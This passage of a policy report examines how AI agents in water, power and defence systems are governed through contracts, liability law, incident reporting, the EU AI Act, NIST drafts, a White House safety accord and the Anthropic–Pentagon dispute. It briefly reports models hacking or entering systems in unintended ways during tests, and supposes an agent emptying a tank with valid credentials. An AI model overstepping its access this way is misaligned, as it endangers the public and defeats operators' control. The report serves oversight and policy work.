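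| Notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | The utility can suspend the agent before its next schedule |
| Limits on how the supplier uses plant data | Tank readings do not end up training someone else's model |
| Operation on site, without a constant internet or cloud link | The supplier has no permanent route into the plant |
| Control over when AI features are on or off | The operator can switch off the email reader and keep the demand forecast |

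Contracts should include a separate clause requiring notice of model changes. In the utility's hypothetical year, the agent could not schedule the pumps for 58 days because the old model suddenly became unavailable. If the contract had required 90 days' notice, the utility could have tested the new model while the old one kept working.

The agencies also want cloud contracts to set out audit capabilities and each side's security duties. A small utility has nobody to send to inspect an AI company's offices, so a right to read an independent auditor's full report would be more useful to it than a right to inspect.

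Liability is harder to negotiate. One company may make the model, another the harness, and a third may install both. After a flood, each could blame the other two. CISA and its partners tell operators to define everyone's responsibilities beforehand, partly to avoid this confusion. The contract should also set the amount of liability. Suppose the supplier charges $6,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, a common kind of cap. If a flood costs $200,000, the utility bears 97% of the loss even if the supplier is entirely at fault.

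EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. If defective software causes a householder's cellar to flood, the householder could claim against the software's maker without proving negligence. The directive compensates only individuals, so the utility would still have to claim under its contract.

A customer that pays $6,000 a year can't dictate terms to a large AI company. Fifty utilities buying through one contract might be able to, and they would share the legal costs.

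### Thirteen federal purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) shows what can happen when buyers leave such terms out. The auditors studied 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, covering 44 contracts and other agreements. They picked the purchases for variety, so the results do not represent all federal buying. Most of the systems analysed images, text or data, or ran chatbots, so the lessons for agents are indirect.

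The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't specify them. They have been adding performance measures to later contracts.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share one purchased system's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the data rights. For another purchase, it saved time by using an existing contract, but this left it unable to require testing after the award. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said their standard security wording was too old to protect veterans' information properly.

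A purchase by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, shows why disclosure of AI features comes first on CISA's list. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and it came with a chatbot that the supplier had offered as an extra and no requirement had called for. A chatbot that answers questions about boilers is fairly harmless, but a supplier could bring an agent into a plant the same way.

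Careful buying is slow, and leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Standard clauses would reduce the delay, and officials at all four agencies said they would welcome pre-vetted terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to share such language through a common library. But none of the four required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, so they had little to contribute. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start requiring this.

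Under the same budget office guidance, agencies should test AI on data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use. Private operators could copy this rule. The utility, for example, could keep back 200 contractors' emails for testing.

### Laws that bind now

Most of the rules below were written for cyber security in general. They apply to an agent because it is software on a regulated system.

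| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards | Power companies control changes to important systems, vet suppliers and report attacks | In force, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
| US nuclear cyber security rule | Plants protect computers used for safety, security and emergencies | In force since 2009 |
| US incident-reporting law of 2022 | Infrastructure operators report major cyber incidents within 72 hours | Operators were still preparing for the detailed rules in late September |
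| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Pentagon writes an AI security policy and a security framework for AI suppliers | Law since December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of "high-risk" AI manage risks, keep logs and provide human oversight | In force in part, with the high-risk duties postponed |
| EU NIS2 directive | Essential services manage cyber risks and give first notice of serious incidents within 24 hours | In force through national laws, several of them late |
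| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products build in security and report exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| UK network and information systems regulations | Essential services manage cyber risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | In force since 2018 |
| Australian critical infrastructure law | Operators manage risks and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours | In force |

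The US grid standards already require much of what a configuration review does. Power companies must record the approved configuration of their more important control systems and authorise changes to it. These requirements would cover an agent installed on one of those systems, but probably don't cover PJM's HyperQ, which reads applications in an office.

American water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years, but the law sets no minimum cyber security controls. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to routine inspections of water systems. Several states sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that same October.

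The defence authorisation act binds the Pentagon more than its suppliers. Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write its AI security policy and told it to put the supplier framework into contracts, so a company has no new duty under the act until its own contract includes a clause imposing one.

The UK government introduced a bill in November 2025 to extend the British regulations to large data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and to shorten the first reporting deadline to 24 hours. By contrast, Australia's national AI plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and drops an earlier idea of mandatory guardrails for AI.

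### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act comes closest to a binding rule for agents in infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk when the system is a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An organisation that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure is the limit for large companies.

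These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027, so a European water company probably has another year to prepare.

It is debatable whether the pump agent is a safety component, which the Act defines to include a component whose failure would endanger people or property. The agent's purpose is to save electricity, and separate controllers and float switches prevent a flood if it fails, so a lawyer could argue that it is not a safety component. Without those switches, it would almost certainly be one. The definition gives companies a good reason to keep agents out of safety functions, but a company could also benefit by merely claiming to have done so.

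The Act's introductory text also excludes components used only for cyber security. The surveys of industrial companies found agents in security work, so the high-risk rules may miss many of the agents that operators have.

The Act does not cover AI that armed forces use exclusively for defence. A company that sells the same agent to an army and a port must still comply with the Act when it supplies the port. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes products made only for defence, so the rules for an agent that suggests targets come mainly from the law of armed conflict and from the armed forces themselves.

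### Reporting an agent's own mistakes

Incident-reporting laws could supply the missing records of agents' failures in infrastructure, but some apply only to attacks. The US law of 2022 defines a cyber incident as something that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". The Australian law refers to unauthorised access, modification or impairment. If an agent with valid credentials empties a tank and no attacker is involved, the event arguably meets neither definition, and the utility might not have to report it under these laws.

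The European and British definitions are broader because they focus on harm to the system or service, so a bad enough mistake by the operator's own agent should count. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the maker of a high-risk system will also have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

American and Australian lawmakers could close the gap by making harmful failures of automated systems reportable, with a box on the form to record whether an AI agent was involved. They would also need to set a reporting threshold, because regulators would learn very little if operators had to report every rejected pump schedule.

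### NIST's drafts

NIST is working on several texts that contracts and regulators could later cite. It finalized its general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, before most agents existed. It published the newer work as drafts or plans.

- A concept paper of August 2025 proposes sets of security controls for AI, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents.
- A preliminary draft of December 2025 applies NIST's well-known cyber security framework to AI.
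- An initiative on standards for agents, announced in February 2026, covers their security and identity.
- A concept note of April 2026 outlines a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, but a contract can make any of it binding by citing it. The utility should cite a dated version, because a supplier that agrees to follow "NIST guidance on agents" could reasonably choose whichever draft suits it. Testing is less developed, and NIST officials told GAO that universal, well-defined tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services vary so much.

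### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as several companies' models had done during tests that summer.

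The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and names SpaceX as a signatory in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same day.

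The auditors may therefore start a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The controls are meant to detect problems in "critical areas", which the companies and the government have not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. The standards are also internal, so each company could set a different minimum.

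The accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones. It covers OpenAI when its own staff use an agent, but not a hospital, a water utility or the Pentagon when they use one. Only four of the eight companies that Senator Warren's office listed as providing AI for the Pentagon's classified networks signed it: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA.

Operators may still benefit indirectly from the accord, since a model less inclined to break into other systems is safer for everyone who uses it. They could benefit more by negotiating a right to see the auditor's findings in their own contracts. An operator that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own premises will not benefit from the accord.

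### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The accord leaves open who decides what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic and the Pentagon have disputed this for most of 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), based on the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

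The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during an operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions that the contract allowed.

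Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argues that the government punished it for its views. A judge in San Francisco accepted that argument in August and struck down a parallel designation made under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The appeals court, however, rejected the retaliation claim.

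Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are only limited evidence.

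### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's January strategy lets the user decide how to use AI models, within the law. According to GAO, the strategy includes in Responsible AI the use of models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

There is a strong case for elected governments, rather than AI companies, setting the limits on military use of AI. A government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. A company also can't see most of what happens in an operation, and if eight suppliers each wrote their own limits, a commander would have to remember eight sets of rules.

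A contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits on autonomous weapons. The main US rule on these weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. International law also applies, but it contains no general ban on them.

Limits based on reliability are different from limits on purpose. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, which a model's maker is well placed to judge. A pump maker states the highest pressure at which its pump is safe, and a customer who exceeds it takes on the risk. Similarly, an AI company could state the conditions in which it has tested a model, and an armed force that wanted to use the model outside those conditions could run its own tests and have a named official accept responsibility.

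However accurate a model is, people will disagree about whether a government should use it for surveillance of its own citizens. Congress should settle that question, because neither a company nor a defence department should decide it alone. Until Congress does, a company should be free to refuse a sale, and the department should be free to buy elsewhere. The supply chain label goes further, because it also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the department.

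The Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown is reasonable, and a water utility would have the same fear about a supplier that can change its model at any time. Much of the remedy is also the same. The department could require the supplier to provide a fixed version that runs on the department's own computers and to give notice of any change. That version would still refuse whatever its maker had trained it to refuse, so the department would have to test for refusals before relying on it. Both the department and the utility also need a fallback, because the operator has to do without the model's help whether it refuses or crashes.

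### Binding rules or guidance

The main advantage of binding rules is that busy organisations follow them. The four agencies in GAO's audit knew that recording lessons was useful, and some had written this into their own policies, but staff told the auditors that they did not do it systematically because nothing required it. Common rules also make suppliers easier to compare. Under the accord, a buyer may soon have to read six companies' minimum standards, with no easy way to tell which is strictest.

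Rules are slow to take effect, though. Congress passed the incident-reporting law in March 2022, and operators were still preparing for the detailed rules four and a half years later. If the Pentagon meets its target of deploying new models within 30 days of their release, it could replace its models more than 50 times in that period. A law that required today's best prompt injection filter would be out of date before it took effect.

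Safety cases can produce good paperwork without making a system much safer, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. A utility can buy a template, fill in the name of its AI agent and satisfy an inspector who only reads documents.

The law should probably set a few lasting duties and leave the methods to guidance, which agencies can revise every year. Operators of critical infrastructure should have to keep a register of their agents, be able to stop each one and carry on without it, and report serious failures whether or not an attacker was involved. Suppliers should have to give notice before changing a model. These duties don't depend on how the model works, so they should still apply after many generations of models.

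Specific thresholds fit better in individual agreements like those Utah signs with companies that let AI prescribe medicines. Those agreements are binding, but they expire and the parties can amend them. Writing one for each of thousands of utilities would be too much work for a regulator, so individual agreements suit only the riskiest uses.

Inspectors can make it harder to comply only on paper by asking for demonstrations. At the water utility, an inspector could arrive unannounced, ask the duty operator to switch off the agent, and watch whether the old controllers keep the water level in both tanks between 2.0 and 4.5 metres for the rest of the day.
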